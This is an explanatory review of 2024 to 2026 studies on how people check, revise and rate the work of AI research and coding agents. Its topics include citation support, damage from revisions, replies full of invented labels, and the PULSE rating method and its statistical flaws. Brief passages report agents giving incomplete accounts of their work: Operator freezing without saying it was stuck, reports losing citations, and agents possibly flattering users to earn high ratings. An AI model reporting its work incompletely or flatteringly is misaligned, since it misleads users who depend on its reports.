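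There is much less evidence about how people use research agents' reports than about how they use coding agents' code. *SWE-chat* shows which lines of an agent's code people keep, rewrite or delete, but no public dataset seems to do the same for the paragraphs of a report. Most of the evidence on reports comes from scripted conversations, model judges and small groups of recruited readers.

### The cost of checking sources

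Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, checked the citations of four research agents on three sets of research questions. A model judge found that the sources supported 63% to 83% of the claims that cited them, depending on the agent and the question set. The judge worked from automatic summaries of the web pages, so it may have missed some support. Even so, a reader can't tell from the report alone which citations fail to support their claims.

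In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people checked a data-driven article using purpose-built tools. They took 24 minutes on average to reach six verdicts, or about four minutes each. Suppose a report makes 60 cited claims and the sources support 45 of them. At that rate, checking all 60 would take four hours. A reader who checked six at random would have an 84% chance of finding at least one bad citation, but would miss 13 or 14 of the 15 on average.

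The peer reviewers in *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) had too little time to check every citation, so they concentrated on those behind important claims, such as a paper's account of what earlier work had missed. One skipped the related work if it looked reasonable. Doing this is risky with an agent's report, which can look reasonable throughout even when a quarter of its citations are wrong.

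Grading reports is slow too. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), experts took 45 to 50 minutes to read and rank three reports, and 90 minutes when they also rated each report's coverage and relevance and checked five to eight of its main claims. Each annotator spent tens of hours grading each financial report in *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026). Most users don't need to be that thorough, but benchmark makers rely on model judges because expert grading takes so long.

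*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that a report can score well on quality even when individual citations can't be verified. A buyer who plans to rely on the sources should therefore look for a separate citation score.

### Asking for a change

A user who finds something missing from a report will usually ask the agent to add it. Chen and colleagues tested how agents handle such requests, using 266 questions with rubrics.

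1. The agent writes a report, and a model judge decides whether it meets each criterion fully, partly or not at all.
2. A program picks one unmet criterion at random. A language model turns it into a request in a user's words, based on the judge's explanation of what was missing.
3. The agent revises the report, and the judge marks it again.

In other trials, the request was only about format, such as adding bullet points or a short summary. The researchers wrote 21 sample format requests, and a model chose a suitable one and adapted it to the report. A third kind of message only told the agent to reflect on its report and revise it. Two of the researchers reviewed 100 of the simulated content and format requests and judged nearly all natural, specific and practical.

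The table shows how often each agent made the requested change and how much it damaged. A criterion counts as damaged if the first report met it at least partly and the revised report scored lower on it.

| Agent | Missing content: change made | Missing content: criteria damaged | Format: change made | Format: criteria damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research (o4-mini) | 93.6% | 29.7% | 98.5% | 14.8% |
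| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 92.6% | 34.3% | 85.5% | 27.8% |
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 93.0% | 38.6% | 91.1% | 23.9% |
| Tongyi Deep Research | 90.2% | 31.5% | 94.3% | 23.2% |
| DR Tulu | 90.3% | 23.5% | 94.9% | 14.0% |

With the request to reflect included, each agent damaged 16% to 28% of the criteria on average. Suppose LangChain's agent has written a report that meets 20 criteria, and the user asks for one missing point. The agent will very probably add it, but the report will get worse on about eight of the 20 criteria it already met. The overall score falls less than this suggests, because some of the damage is partial and the new version also happens to cover points the old one missed. LangChain's scores fell by 5 to 12 points, and only DR Tulu's rose on any of the three question sets.

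The format requests are the clearest evidence of a fault, since adding bullet points shouldn't remove information. The damage also doesn't seem to be a grading error. Two of the researchers reviewed 30 criteria that the judge had marked as damaged and agreed with at least 95% of its verdicts on both the old and new reports.

After the request to reflect, Sonar also returned a report with no citations 68% of the time. A user who had already checked the earlier report's sources would have had to ask for them back and check them again.

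In coding, pass-to-pass tests catch this sort of damage automatically. The user of a research agent can compare two versions of a report, but that helps only if the agent has left most sentences alone. If it has reworded everything, the user has to check everything again.

After the first revision, Sonar's reports satisfied 90% of the requests made up to that point, but by the fourth version they satisfied only 66%. Agents damaged their reports less when one message contained several requests, so users may get better results by collecting their comments and sending them together.

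Chen and colleagues also tried two fixes. Turning the request into a detailed edit plan cut the damage from OpenAI's agent from 29.6% to 16.1% on a smaller set of questions. Giving the revision to a separate, fairly small model with web search cut it to 10.7%. This suggests that agents trained to research and write reports are poor at making limited edits, though the researchers say they don't fully understand the cause. Neither fix kept the citations from getting worse. The share of cited claims that were supported fell by 22 points without a fix and by 30 with the separate model.

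These agents all use models from 2025. The stronger o3 version of OpenAI's agent still made its reports worse on 19.1% of criteria when asked to add missing content, but the researchers could afford to run it on only ten questions. A newer agent that keeps its report in a file and edits single passages, as coding agents do, might do much better.

### Replies in the agent's own shorthand

Users also have trouble with the messages that agents send when they finish a job. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents*, call a reply unusable if any of the following is true:

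- the user can't work out what some part of it means from what they have already seen;
- it is in the wrong language;
- it doesn't answer the request.

By this definition, an accurate reply about a successful job can still be unusable. In one example, Claude Opus 5 had been researching how a small model could answer questions about long documents. It replied that one method failed in the way "R07" had described. The user had never seen this label, which a literature index had given to a paper in its search results.

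To detect such problems, the researchers had another model, Gemini 3 Flash, read each reply in the user's place. It saw the user's messages and files and the agent's earlier replies, but none of the agent's searches, notes or tool results. It first listed the questions a user would need answered to understand the reply, such as which paper R07 was. It then had to quote a passage answering each question from what the user had seen, and the reply failed if it couldn't.

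Eight models each wrote 60 replies across four scripted projects, two in research and two in business. The table gives the share of replies that failed. A tool-calling turn is a step in which the agent uses at least one tool.

| Model | All replies | After no tool calls | After three or more tool-calling turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 82% | 67% | 89% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 65% | 71% | 71% |
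| MiniMax M3 | 53% | 43% | 62% |
| GLM-5.3 | 52% | 43% | 68% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 56% | 76% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 50% | 63% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 48% | 39% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30% | 20% | 54% |
| All models | 54% | 48% | 70% |

Claude Opus 5 did more work before replying than GPT-5.6 Sol, but this doesn't explain the whole gap in their failure rates, because Claude Opus 5 also failed far more often when neither model had used any tools.

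The failures after long stretches of work occur because the agent's report relies on things the user hasn't seen. An agent that runs twenty experiments needs names for them, so it makes some up and writes them in its notes. It rereads the notes as it works, then uses the same names in its report to a user who has never read the notes. In some cases the name came from an earlier session, because the harness had loaded the agent's old notes into the new one. About 42% of the failed replies contained a label that the agent had invented, and 46% referred to something the user hadn't seen, such as a file section or the output of a run.

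People also use invented labels that their readers don't know, such as a team's abbreviations in a message to an outsider. But an agent can avoid doing this. None of GPT-5.6 Sol's failed replies contained an invented label. They mostly failed because they left technical terms unexplained or requests unanswered.

The researchers then had the models rewrite their replies at 256 points in these projects. A general notice that the user had seen only the conversation lowered the failure rate only from 52% to 50%. A message with specific requirements, such as answering the request first and defining any name the user hadn't seen, lowered it to 43%. Having DeepSeek V4 Pro rewrite the finished reply under the same requirements lowered it to 36%. Replies also contained fewer errors and omissions after either of the last two changes.

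Human readers broadly agreed with the model. Five annotators labelled 300 replies. The majority failed 191 of them and the model failed 205. The two verdicts matched on 82% of replies, with a kappa of 0.60 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Each annotator's kappa against the majority of the other four was between 0.57 and 0.68. In a separate blind comparison, annotators failed 52% of the original replies and 32% of the rewritten ones.

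"Unusable" is a strong word for some of these replies, since one unexplained name is enough to fail. A user could often ask what R07 was and get an answer in seconds. The system prompt may also have raised the failure rates, because it instructed the agents to keep running notes, where many of the invented names first appeared. But the fix takes only one extra instruction or model call, so there is little reason to leave the work to the user.

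### Novices with general-purpose agents

Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people use two general-purpose agents, Manus and OpenAI's Operator. The participants had used chatbots but never an agent. Each tried two of three tasks: planning a holiday, making slides for a talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development.

Most finished their tasks, which the researchers had chosen to be easy. They still ran into five kinds of difficulty.

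| Difficulty | Example |
|---|---|
| Not knowing what the agent could do | One participant thought the first prompt had to be perfect |
| Being asked for trust too early | Operator wanted a participant to log in to Google before it had produced anything |
| Different ideas of how to work together | An agent made slides about bats that were almost all pictures, for someone who knew little about bats |
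| Too much to read | Long progress logs buried the important steps |
| The agent not noticing its own limits | Operator froze on slide-making websites without saying that it was stuck |

Fourteen of the 31 users encountered at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a bot. Some didn't realise anything had gone wrong, and others blamed themselves.

Several participants thought it would be quicker to start again than to ask for changes. One felt that removing a block of text from a slide took longer than making the other seven slides. These impressions fit the results on report revision, but the researchers didn't time the alternatives.

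Participants nevertheless rated the agents well on a standard usability questionnaire, with average scores between 70 and 91 out of 100. Shome and colleagues think both the praise and the difficulties were genuine, and that novelty may explain some of the praise. The sessions lasted an hour, too short to show whether people would have learned to work around the problems or grown tired of them. Both products have changed since then.

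### Working on a draft together

*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) studied closer cooperation, in which a person and an agent shared an editor and either could change the document or send a message at any time. In the main study, 99 people worked with a GPT-4o agent in 150 sessions to plan trips, analyse tables of data, or write the section of a research paper that summarises related work.

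Besides the quality of the result, the researchers measured whether the pair finished, how satisfied the person was with the collaboration, and how evenly the two shared the initiative. For the last of these, a model picked out the messages that directed the work or settled what the two had agreed on. If p is the person's share of those messages and q is the agent's, the balance is

H = −(p log₂ p + q log₂ q).

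H is 1 when both take the initiative equally often and 0 when only one of them does. A 70/30 split gives 0.88, and an 84/16 split gives 0.63.

| | Travel plan | Data analysis | Related-work section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint result preferred to that of an agent working alone | 86% | 74% | 66% |
| Person's rating of the result (0 to 1) | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Balance of initiative | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
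| Satisfaction with the collaboration (1 to 5) | 3.78 | 4.06 | 3.06 |

The related-work section is closest to what a research agent writes, and it scored lowest in every row. People had firm views about which papers belonged together and often had to direct the agent step by step. They still preferred the joint result two times out of three, so comparing only the finished texts would not have shown how little they enjoyed producing it.

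The preference figures don't show that collaboration was worth the effort. The agent working alone had only the original request, while the joint result also drew on the person's knowledge and labour, and the researchers didn't subtract the time the collaboration took. Communication failures, such as an agent failing to report its progress or summarising its work badly, occurred in 65% of the sessions.

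In a smaller experiment, professional travel planners and data analysts used two versions of the same agent. One version made the person and the agent take turns, and the other let either act at any time. Without turn-taking, the quality of the results was only slightly higher, at 0.84 instead of 0.81 for travel and 0.81 instead of 0.79 for data analysis. But 70% of participants preferred that version for each task. The two versions would have scored nearly the same on a benchmark that measured only the results.

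Agents have improved a great deal since GPT-4o, but some of the difficulty in using their reports comes from the user. In *Hands-on Experience with Devin*, Shao describes the public release of STORM, an earlier system that researched and wrote articles. STORM had done well in its paper's evaluation, yet about a third of user ratings were 3 or lower out of 5. Some users complained that their own thinking had changed while the agent was working. A faster agent might help with that problem, but better writing would not fix it.

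### Whether report scores match readers' preferences

A buyer could tolerate some of these gaps if benchmark scores predicted which reports people preferred. Several 2026 studies have tested whether they do, with mixed results.

Hwang and colleagues examined ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of computer-science questions. Its scores agreed with experts' preferences on 51.6% of pairs of reports, counting ties as a possible answer. Two experts agreed with each other only slightly more often, on 55.0% of pairs. The experts weighted citations, coverage and relevance differently, so no single score could have matched all their preferences.

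The benchmark's scores matched experts' preferences more closely for systems than for individual reports, with correlations of 0.40 and 0.25 (1 would mean identical rankings). The scores can therefore help a buyer somewhat in choosing an agent, but a user can't assume that the higher-scoring of two reports will suit them better.

Other studies found closer agreement between automatic evaluators and people. The evaluator in *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) marks reports against a rubric and also compares them directly. It matched people's choices on 69 of 80 pairs. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), automatic scores correlated with expert assessments of 72 reports at 0.78 to 0.83. A model judge in *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, more often than the experts agreed with each other, but this test used only ten pairs.

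These percentages aren't directly comparable. Hwang and colleagues found that agreement drops when the systems are close in quality, so a study can get a high figure by including some obviously weak reports. The evaluation method also matters. Wu and colleagues tested their evaluator on 119 revisions that people had confirmed as better, worse or unchanged. It scored 64.2% on macro-F1, a measure of classification accuracy, while marking each report separately scored 37.8%, apparently because separate marks miss many differences that readers notice.

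In *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 105 people with experience of writing AI papers compared literature reviews without knowing who or what had written them. AI systems won only 23.0% of the decisive comparisons with human drafts. An ordinary model judge, however, ranked the human drafts eighth out of ten and put GPT-5.2 first by a large margin.

A second model judge would not have exposed the mistake, because the two judges tested agreed with each other much more often than with the experts. Showing the judge examples of experts' choices raised its correlation with the experts' ranking of systems from 0.47 to 0.79. Automatic grading can therefore track expert opinion, but someone has to collect the opinions first, and a score from an untested judge deserves little trust.

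Even without a faulty judge, which agent ranks first can depend on the measure. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) compared three agents on 70 consulting tasks. OpenAI's o3 had the highest overall score, while Gemini had the most responses that passed every automatic check. Only 13% to 16% of each agent's responses met the benchmark's standard for acceptance, with no clear winner.

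Readers' preferences have their own biases. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,038 votes from 779 people who had submitted their own data and compared two anonymous analyses of it. People chose the analysis with more figures or more pages more often than model judges did, while the judges put more weight on validation and statistical support. Claude Opus 5 came first in the voting, even though it had the highest rate of unusable replies in Jiang and colleagues' study. Both results can be right, since the voters compared complete analyses that included charts and the other study tested messages in the middle of a project. But a vote for the longer analysis doesn't mean that the voter checked it, and whoever relies on it still has to check the extra pages.

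## Measuring user satisfaction in live products

A vote between two finished analyses shows which one a reader prefers, but not what it was like to work with the agent. A company that runs an agent can ask users for a rating after each piece of work, although most won't give one. In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) proposed PULSE, a method for learning more from the few ratings users do give. They tested it on the web version of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, with 15,000 users and over 36,000 sessions. The users were doing their own work, mostly fixing bugs and writing new programs.

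### How PULSE works

1. Whenever the agent stops working, the chat window invites the user to rate its performance from one to five stars. If a user rates several stretches of work in one session, PULSE averages them. Users rated 1,747 sessions, about 5% of the total, and the average was 4.07.
2. A model predicts the rating of every session from 15 features. Two describe the user's messages (their mood and their number). Eight describe the type of task and the agent's apparent faults, such as misunderstanding the request or leaving work unfinished. The other five record actions in git, the tool that tracks versions of the code. One of these is a "push", which sends finished changes to a shared copy of the project.
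3. An estimator combines the predictions with the real ratings.

For each version of the agent, the estimated average rating is

μ = Y + λ × (F_unrated − F_rated).

Y is the average real rating. F_unrated is the average prediction for sessions that users didn't rate, and F_rated is the average prediction for those they did. If the rated sessions are a random sample, these two averages should differ only by chance, so the difference roughly shows how unrepresentative the sample happened to be. The factor λ sets how much to correct for this. PULSE extends the method described in *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023), in which λ = 0 ignores the predictions and λ = 1 uses them in full. In that method, λ is set to the value that should give the most precise estimate.

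Suppose a company compares two agents and λ is 0.5 for both.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average real rating | 4.20 | 4.00 |
| Average prediction, rated sessions | 4.10 | 3.90 |
| Average prediction, unrated sessions | 3.90 | 4.00 |
| Estimate | 4.10 | 4.05 |

The model predicts higher ratings for agent A's rated sessions than for its unrated ones, so A's average real rating is probably a little too high. The corrected estimate is 4.20 + 0.5 × (3.90 − 4.10) = 4.10. The same correction raises agent B's estimate, and A's lead shrinks from 0.20 stars to 0.05. The predictions don't have to be right on average, because if the model guessed one star too high for every session, the error would cancel out in the subtraction.

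### What changed the ratings

Chen and colleagues randomly assigned each new conversation to a version of the agent and ran each comparison for two to three weeks. Two comparisons changed the model. A third had the agent write a task list for complex jobs, show it to the user and update it during the work. The fourth had the agent summarise older parts of the conversation after 80 steps instead of 120, which should save about half a cent per step. The table gives the change in satisfaction, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

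| Comparison | Real ratings only | With predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4 | +3.9% (−4.0 to 11.8) | +5.0% (2.0 to 8.1) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5 | −7.5% (−13.6 to −1.3) | −6.9% (−11.6 to −2.1) |
| No plan to visible plan | +5.3% (−0.3 to 10.9) | +3.1% (1.4 to 4.9) |
| Change in memory threshold | 3.2% (−4.7 to 11.0) | 5.8% (−1.6 to 13.2) |

Chen and colleagues report the first two effects as 5.86% and −7.8% in their text, but their intervals fit the smaller figures in the table. Judging by the width of the intervals, 7% is a little under 0.3 stars.

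They conclude that the choice of model matters more to users than changes to the harness. The real ratings barely support this, since showing a plan raised them by more than the upgrade from Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. The memory result was not significant, but the interval is wide, and the results don't make clear which of the two settings did better. Trimming may have saved money without lowering user satisfaction, but the results don't rule out a drop.

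Users rated GPT-5 below Claude Sonnet 4. This is the best-supported result because it is statistically significant even without the predictions. Both models cost about $3 per conversation, so price doesn't explain the difference. GPT-5 ran at high reasoning effort, so users may have had to wait longer for it.

Chen and colleagues looked for an explanation in users' behaviour. In GPT-5 sessions, users sent an average of 13.5 messages instead of 19.2, and the share of sessions with a push fell from 61% to 45%. They suggest that users were giving up early. But users also sent fewer messages when they could see a plan (13.2 instead of 19.2), and those sessions got higher ratings. The paper's text describes this as an increase, but its table shows a decrease. A short conversation may mean that the user gave up or that the agent finished the job quickly, so a product team can't infer satisfaction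 from the number of messages alone.

The labels for the agent's faults are hard to interpret for a similar reason. GPT-5 appeared to misunderstand users in 18% of sessions and Claude Sonnet 4 in 28%, the opposite of what the ratings would suggest. The model that assigned these labels was given only the users' messages, so it couldn't detect a misunderstanding if the user left without mentioning it.

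### Why the narrower intervals are doubtful

PULSE's main statistical claim is that its confidence intervals were about 40% narrower than those from real ratings alone. A product team using only real ratings would need almost three times as many to get the same precision. But PULSE's predictions seem far too weak to produce such a gain.

When unrated sessions greatly outnumber rated ones, the method should narrow an interval to about √(1 − r²) times its original width, where r is the correlation between predicted and real ratings. Chen and colleagues tried three kinds of prediction model and measured r on held-out sessions.

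| Prediction model | r | Expected narrowing | Narrowing in the four comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.24 | 3% | 3% to 6% |
| Gradient boosting | 0.27 | 4% | 1% to 51% |
| Random forest | 0.29 | 4% | 6% to 65% |

The logistic regression performed about as well as expected. The random forest, which Chen and colleagues used for their main results, would have needed a correlation of about 0.94 to narrow an interval by 65%. Chance can't explain an increase from 0.29 to 0.94 in a sample of around 300 ratings.

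A likely explanation is that the random forest made its predictions for sessions it had trained on. A random forest can nearly memorise its training data, while a logistic regression with a few features can't. Chen and colleagues used one prediction model for all four comparisons, and they don't state that the predictions behind the intervals came from held-out sessions. If the predictions came from training sessions instead, memorised ratings would have made them look more accurate than they were, and the intervals would have been too narrow.

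In *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) call this mistake "double-dipping." They estimated four quantities from housing data, using intervals that should have contained the true value 90% of the time. In the worst case they tested, three of the four intervals contained it only about half the time. The rate rose to roughly 90% when they made the predictions with a model that hadn't seen the data.

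Chen and colleagues could easily fix PULSE's problem with the existing data by splitting the rated sessions into five groups and predicting each group with a model trained on the other four. Until someone does this, the benefits of Claude Sonnet 4 over Claude 3.7 Sonnet and of showing a plan are unproven, since both are statistically significant only when the predictions are included. The method is sound, but with predictions this weak it probably doesn't much reduce the number of ratings needed.

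### Ratings compared with seven benchmarks

Chen and colleagues also compared the ratings with benchmark scores. They sorted sessions into seven task types and matched each with a benchmark. Each figure in the table is the newer model's lead over the older one, so a negative number means the older model did better.

| Task type and benchmark | Claude 3.7 to 4: ratings | Claude 3.7 to 4: benchmark | Claude 4 to GPT-5: ratings | Claude 4 to GPT-5: benchmark |
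|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing code (SWT-Bench) | 24.2% | 22.8% | 4.0% | 21.8% |
| Fixing continuous integration (Long Code Arena) | 20.0% | −4.4% | 24.1% | 28.9% |
| Fixing issues in a codebase (SWE-bench) | 15.7% | 12.4% | 7.5% | 1.8% |
| Fixing underspecified issues (Ambig-SWE) | 14.1% | 9.7% | −6.1% | 15.8% |
| Deep research (GAIA) | 11.6% | 0.0% | −7.8% | 14.6% |
| Administrative tasks (TheAgentCompany) | 4.1% | 2.3% | −4.6% | −0.8% |
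| Writing code from scratch (Commit0) | 0.6% | −5.5% | −17.9% | 19.0% |

GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of the seven benchmarks, yet users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 on four of the seven task types and overall. Benchmark scores and user ratings differed most on writing code from scratch, where GPT-5 led by 19 points on the benchmark but trailed by almost 18 in the ratings.

The correlations in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* are less reliable. The table gives a correlation between the ratings and the benchmarks of 0.66 for the two Claude models and −0.18 for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, though the text gives −0.11 for the second pair. Recalculating from the printed figures gives 0.63 and +0.30, both for the 2025 preprint and for the version published at ICML 2026. The first difference is small, but the second changes the sign. The conference abstract still describes the GPT-5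 result as an "anti-correlation", which the printed figures don't support.

Seven points are also too few to support a positive correlation. The rough 95% range is −0.24 to 0.94 for the first comparison and −0.58 to 0.86 for the second. Removing just the continuous integration row changes the second correlation from +0.30 to −0.35.

The points are also noisy. With 150 ratings per version, the full comparisons had margins of error of 6 to 8 percentage points. Some task types may have had as few as 35 ratings per version, which would roughly double the margin. Five of the seven rating differences between Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 are smaller than that.

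Correlation is the wrong test for a buyer who wants to know which model users will prefer, because it measures whether GPT-5's lead in the ratings was larger on the tasks where its benchmark lead was larger. If each of GPT-5's benchmark leads were 20 points smaller, the correlation would be the same, but GPT-5 would lose on five of the seven benchmarks.

The stronger evidence is that users rated GPT-5 significantly lower overall than the model it beat by an average of 14.5 points on the benchmarks. The mix of tasks probably contributed. When the seven task types are weighted equally, the difference in ratings is almost exactly zero, because GPT-5's large lead in fixing continuous integration offsets its poor result in writing code from scratch. Many OpenHands users were writing programs from scratch, and presumably far fewer needed help with continuous integration.

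In both comparisons, the SWE-bench row, which covers ordinary bug fixing, favours the same model as the ratings. This conflicts with Chen and colleagues' suggestion that benchmarks and ratings agreed best outside ordinary bug fixing. The results show that benchmarks can rank the wrong model first for a group of users, but two comparisons of obsolete models can't show how often this happens.

### Who gives a rating and what it means

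People who rate a session may differ from people who don't. Suppose an agent has 1,000 sessions, of which 600 deserve five stars and 400 deserve two, so the true average is 3.8. If 7% of the happy users leave a rating but only 2% of the unhappy ones do, the company receives 42 fives and 8 twos, which average 4.5.

The error cancels out in a comparison if it is the same for both agents, but it may differ. Suppose a second agent has equally satisfied users, but its failures are more irritating and 7% of its unhappy users leave a rating too. Its average rating would be 3.8, making it look much worse than the first agent. PULSE can't fully correct for this, because it assumes that rated and unrated sessions come from the same population. When Song and colleagues made the chance of observing an outcome depend on the outcome itself, every method they tested gave biased results, including the one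 that used no predictions.

Star ratings are also vague. One user may give three stars because the code is poor and another because the agent was slow. *ParanoiaEval* (2026), which studies unnecessary work by coding agents, uses a more specific scale. Five means that the code is easy to maintain, took a reasonable time and needs no corrections. Four allows one minor correction, and two means noticeable extra maintenance, wasted time or several corrections. Participants also say whether they would accept the work as it is. They rate only runs that completed the task, so any differences in their ratings must come from something else. A live product could borrow this scale, though fewer users might answer if they had to read it first.

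Even a careful rating comes too early to reflect some problems. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the group behind PULSE, calls ratings subjective and noisy. It notes that a rating may reflect a first impression or an accidental click, and that users may discover a bug only after giving it. Participants in *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) preferred a coding agent to a chatbot even though they recognised that they understood their code less well. Their employer couldn't tell from a high rating that they might struggle to maintain the code later. Users can also rate an agent highly because it flatters them.

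Ratings are still related to whether the agent finishes the job. In PULSE, the two most useful features for predicting a rating were the mood of the user's messages and whether the agent had pushed code. This suggests that satisfaction reflects more than friendliness. However, pushing code doesn't prove that the work was good, and no single feature predicted the ratings well.

All 15 together also predicted the ratings poorly. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.29 with the ratings, which means they accounted for about 8% of the variation. Three language models that read the whole session and judged the user's satisfaction did worse, with correlations of 0.14 to 0.23. Their typical errors were also much larger, partly because nobody had shown them examples of how these users gave stars. A team that replaced its users' ratings with a model's would therefore get a poor idea of how satisfied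 any particular user was.

### Choosing between two suggestions

A product can avoid the vagueness of star ratings by having users choose between two results. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did this with code completion, in which a model suggests the next few lines as a developer types. Its free extension for the VS Code editor shows suggestions from two models, one above the other. The developer can accept the top one with Tab, accept the bottom one with Shift+Tab, or ignore both and keep typing. Accepting a suggestion counts as a vote for its model, so voting takes no extra work.

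Over three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes on ten models. Chi and colleagues ranked the models with the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives each model a strength β and sets the chance that model i beats model j at

e^β_i / (e^β_i + e^β_j).

If one model's β is 0.4 higher than another's, it should win about 60% of their contests. The ranking barely correlated with the models' order on three coding benchmarks (0.10, −0.15 and −0.10). It correlated more strongly with the rankings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on chat replies (0.48 for the general ranking and 0.62 for the coding one).

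These correlations are also uncertain because they come from at most ten models. A rough 95% range is about zero to 0.90 for the correlation of 0.62, and −0.57 to 0.69 for the correlation of 0.10. The pattern fits Chi and colleagues' view that people's preferences reflect something the benchmarks don't measure, but another set of ten models could give quite different correlations.

The type of task had a large effect on which model users preferred. Chi and colleagues called a change in win rate substantial if it exceeded 16.6 percentage points. Win rates changed that much in 31% of the possible comparisons between models when the task moved from algorithm problems to ordinary website and server code, but in only 7% when the language moved from Python to others. Algorithm problems are common in benchmarks but made up only 18% of what the developers were working on.

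Developers were also less likely to accept either suggestion the longer they had to wait. But the extension waits until both suggestions are ready before it shows them, so a model doesn't lose votes for being slower than the other. This makes the comparison of the code fairer, but it leaves out differences in speed that users of a real product would notice.

The votes are even scarcer than PULSE's ratings. The extension served over 4.5 million suggestions, and well under 1% of them led to a vote. Developers also took a median of only seven seconds to choose, which may be enough to judge a few lines but not a patch that changes several files. To vote on two agents in the same way, a user would have to review two complete attempts at every job. PULSE avoids this by randomly assigning one version of the agent to each conversation, but it then has to rely on star ratings.

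### Accepted code and retained code

Product companies also look at what users do with the code. The simplest signal is whether users accept it. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, a newsletter unrelated to the PULSE method, data from Cursor shows higher acceptance rates for more expensive models. The same data shows that developers accept almost half of the AI's changes without manually reviewing them. In those cases, acceptance is weak evidence of the code's quality.

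Cursor also reports the cost per accepted line, which can be high even for a cheap model if users reject most of its work. But wordy code lowers this figure. Suppose an agent charges ten cents for either version of the shop's filter for cancelled orders. The eleven-line version costs less than a cent per line and the two-line version costs five cents per line, though the shorter one is better.

A company can measure how much of an agent's code remains over time. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Cursor's Heule and Katz describe a "Keep Rate", the share of an agent's proposed changes still in the user's codebase after fixed intervals. The rate falls when users rewrite the code themselves or have the agent fix it. Wang and colleagues measure "code survival", the number of lines that remain in the final merged change divided by the number in the agent's commits. *SWE-chat* uses the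 same name for the share of the agent's lines that reach the commit.

These measures can give very different results for the same code. Suppose an agent writes 100 lines. The user deletes 20 before the commit, a reviewer removes 10 more before the merge, and a colleague replaces another 30 the following week. Of the original 100 lines, 80 remain at the commit, 70 at the merge, and 40 after the colleague's changes.

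| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *SWE-chat*'s code survival | 80/100 | 80% |
| Wang and colleagues' code survival | 70/80 | 87.5% |
| Keep Rate after a week | 40/100 | 40% |

A company that quotes a code retention rate should say when it starts and stops counting. Like acceptance, retention can be high simply because nobody has read the code. Replacing code isn't always a complaint either, since a colleague may have been adding a feature that nobody had planned a week earlier.

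Wang and colleagues could calculate code survival for only 4% of the 151,837 stretches of agent work they collected, mostly because they couldn't link the rest to particular commits. They knew whether a pull request was merged for 6%. Data on code survival can therefore be as scarce as ratings, at least outside a company that controls the editor.

The researchers used the data to train models that predict whether an agent's work will succeed. Models trained only on benchmark runs, where success means passing tests, scored 0.45 to 0.48 at predicting whether users would keep or merge the work, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Survival was a better training signal than merging, probably because a merge gives every stretch of work behind a pull request the same label, even a stretch that was mostly replaced by a later one.

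At Cursor, Heule and Katz test changes to the harness on randomly chosen users and track the Keep Rate, speed and cost. They also use a language model to judge from users' replies whether the agent did its job. It probably did if the user moves on to the next feature, and probably didn't if the user pastes in an error message. In one test, a more expensive model for summarising the conversation made almost no difference to quality, so they dropped it. They don't publish Keep Rates, so a buyer can't use them to compare Cursor with other products.

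Merged and reverted changes are easier for outsiders to interpret. A study reported by Cursor found that companies merged 39% more pull requests after its agent became available, relative to a comparison group, and the share they later reverted did not change significantly. The stable revert rate is some evidence that the extra changes weren't noticeably worse, though it would miss poor code that nobody reverted.

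*PersonaCodeBench* (2026) describes Agent Arena, another platform that tests agents in live sessions. The platform randomly assigns components of the agent and separately records whether users confirm that the task is done, whether they praise or complain, and how much steering the agent needs. The steering measure counts both the turns without corrections and the burden of repeated corrections. If a new model completed more tasks but needed more steering, a single star rating might not change, but these measures would show both effects.

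## Testing agents with simulated users

Users of a live product bring different tasks, so two agents rarely get the same one. A simulated user, played by a language model, can give every agent the same request and correct each one when it goes wrong. In the most direct test of this kind, agents with higher pass rates also needed fewer corrections. This is the best evidence so far that agents with higher task accuracy require less effort from their users.

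### Rebuilding recorded sessions

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built *SWE-Together*, a benchmark from Meta, starting with 11,260 recorded sessions from four public collections, including SWE-chat. They couldn't simply resend the recorded messages to a new agent, because a complaint about committing code too early, for example, makes no sense to an agent that hasn't committed anything. So they turned the sessions into tasks in four steps.

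1. A program discards sessions with only one user message, no code changes or no public repository. It also discards those in which the user wrote most of the final code.
2. A language model discards jobs that depend on something outside the code, such as a private password or a live service.
3. An agent restores the project to its state at the start of the session. It then writes a brief for the simulated user, covering what the real user wanted and what had prompted each later message.
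4. A language model writes a rubric of weighted goals, which stays fixed for every agent that attempts the task.

Only 109 sessions survived, just under 1%.

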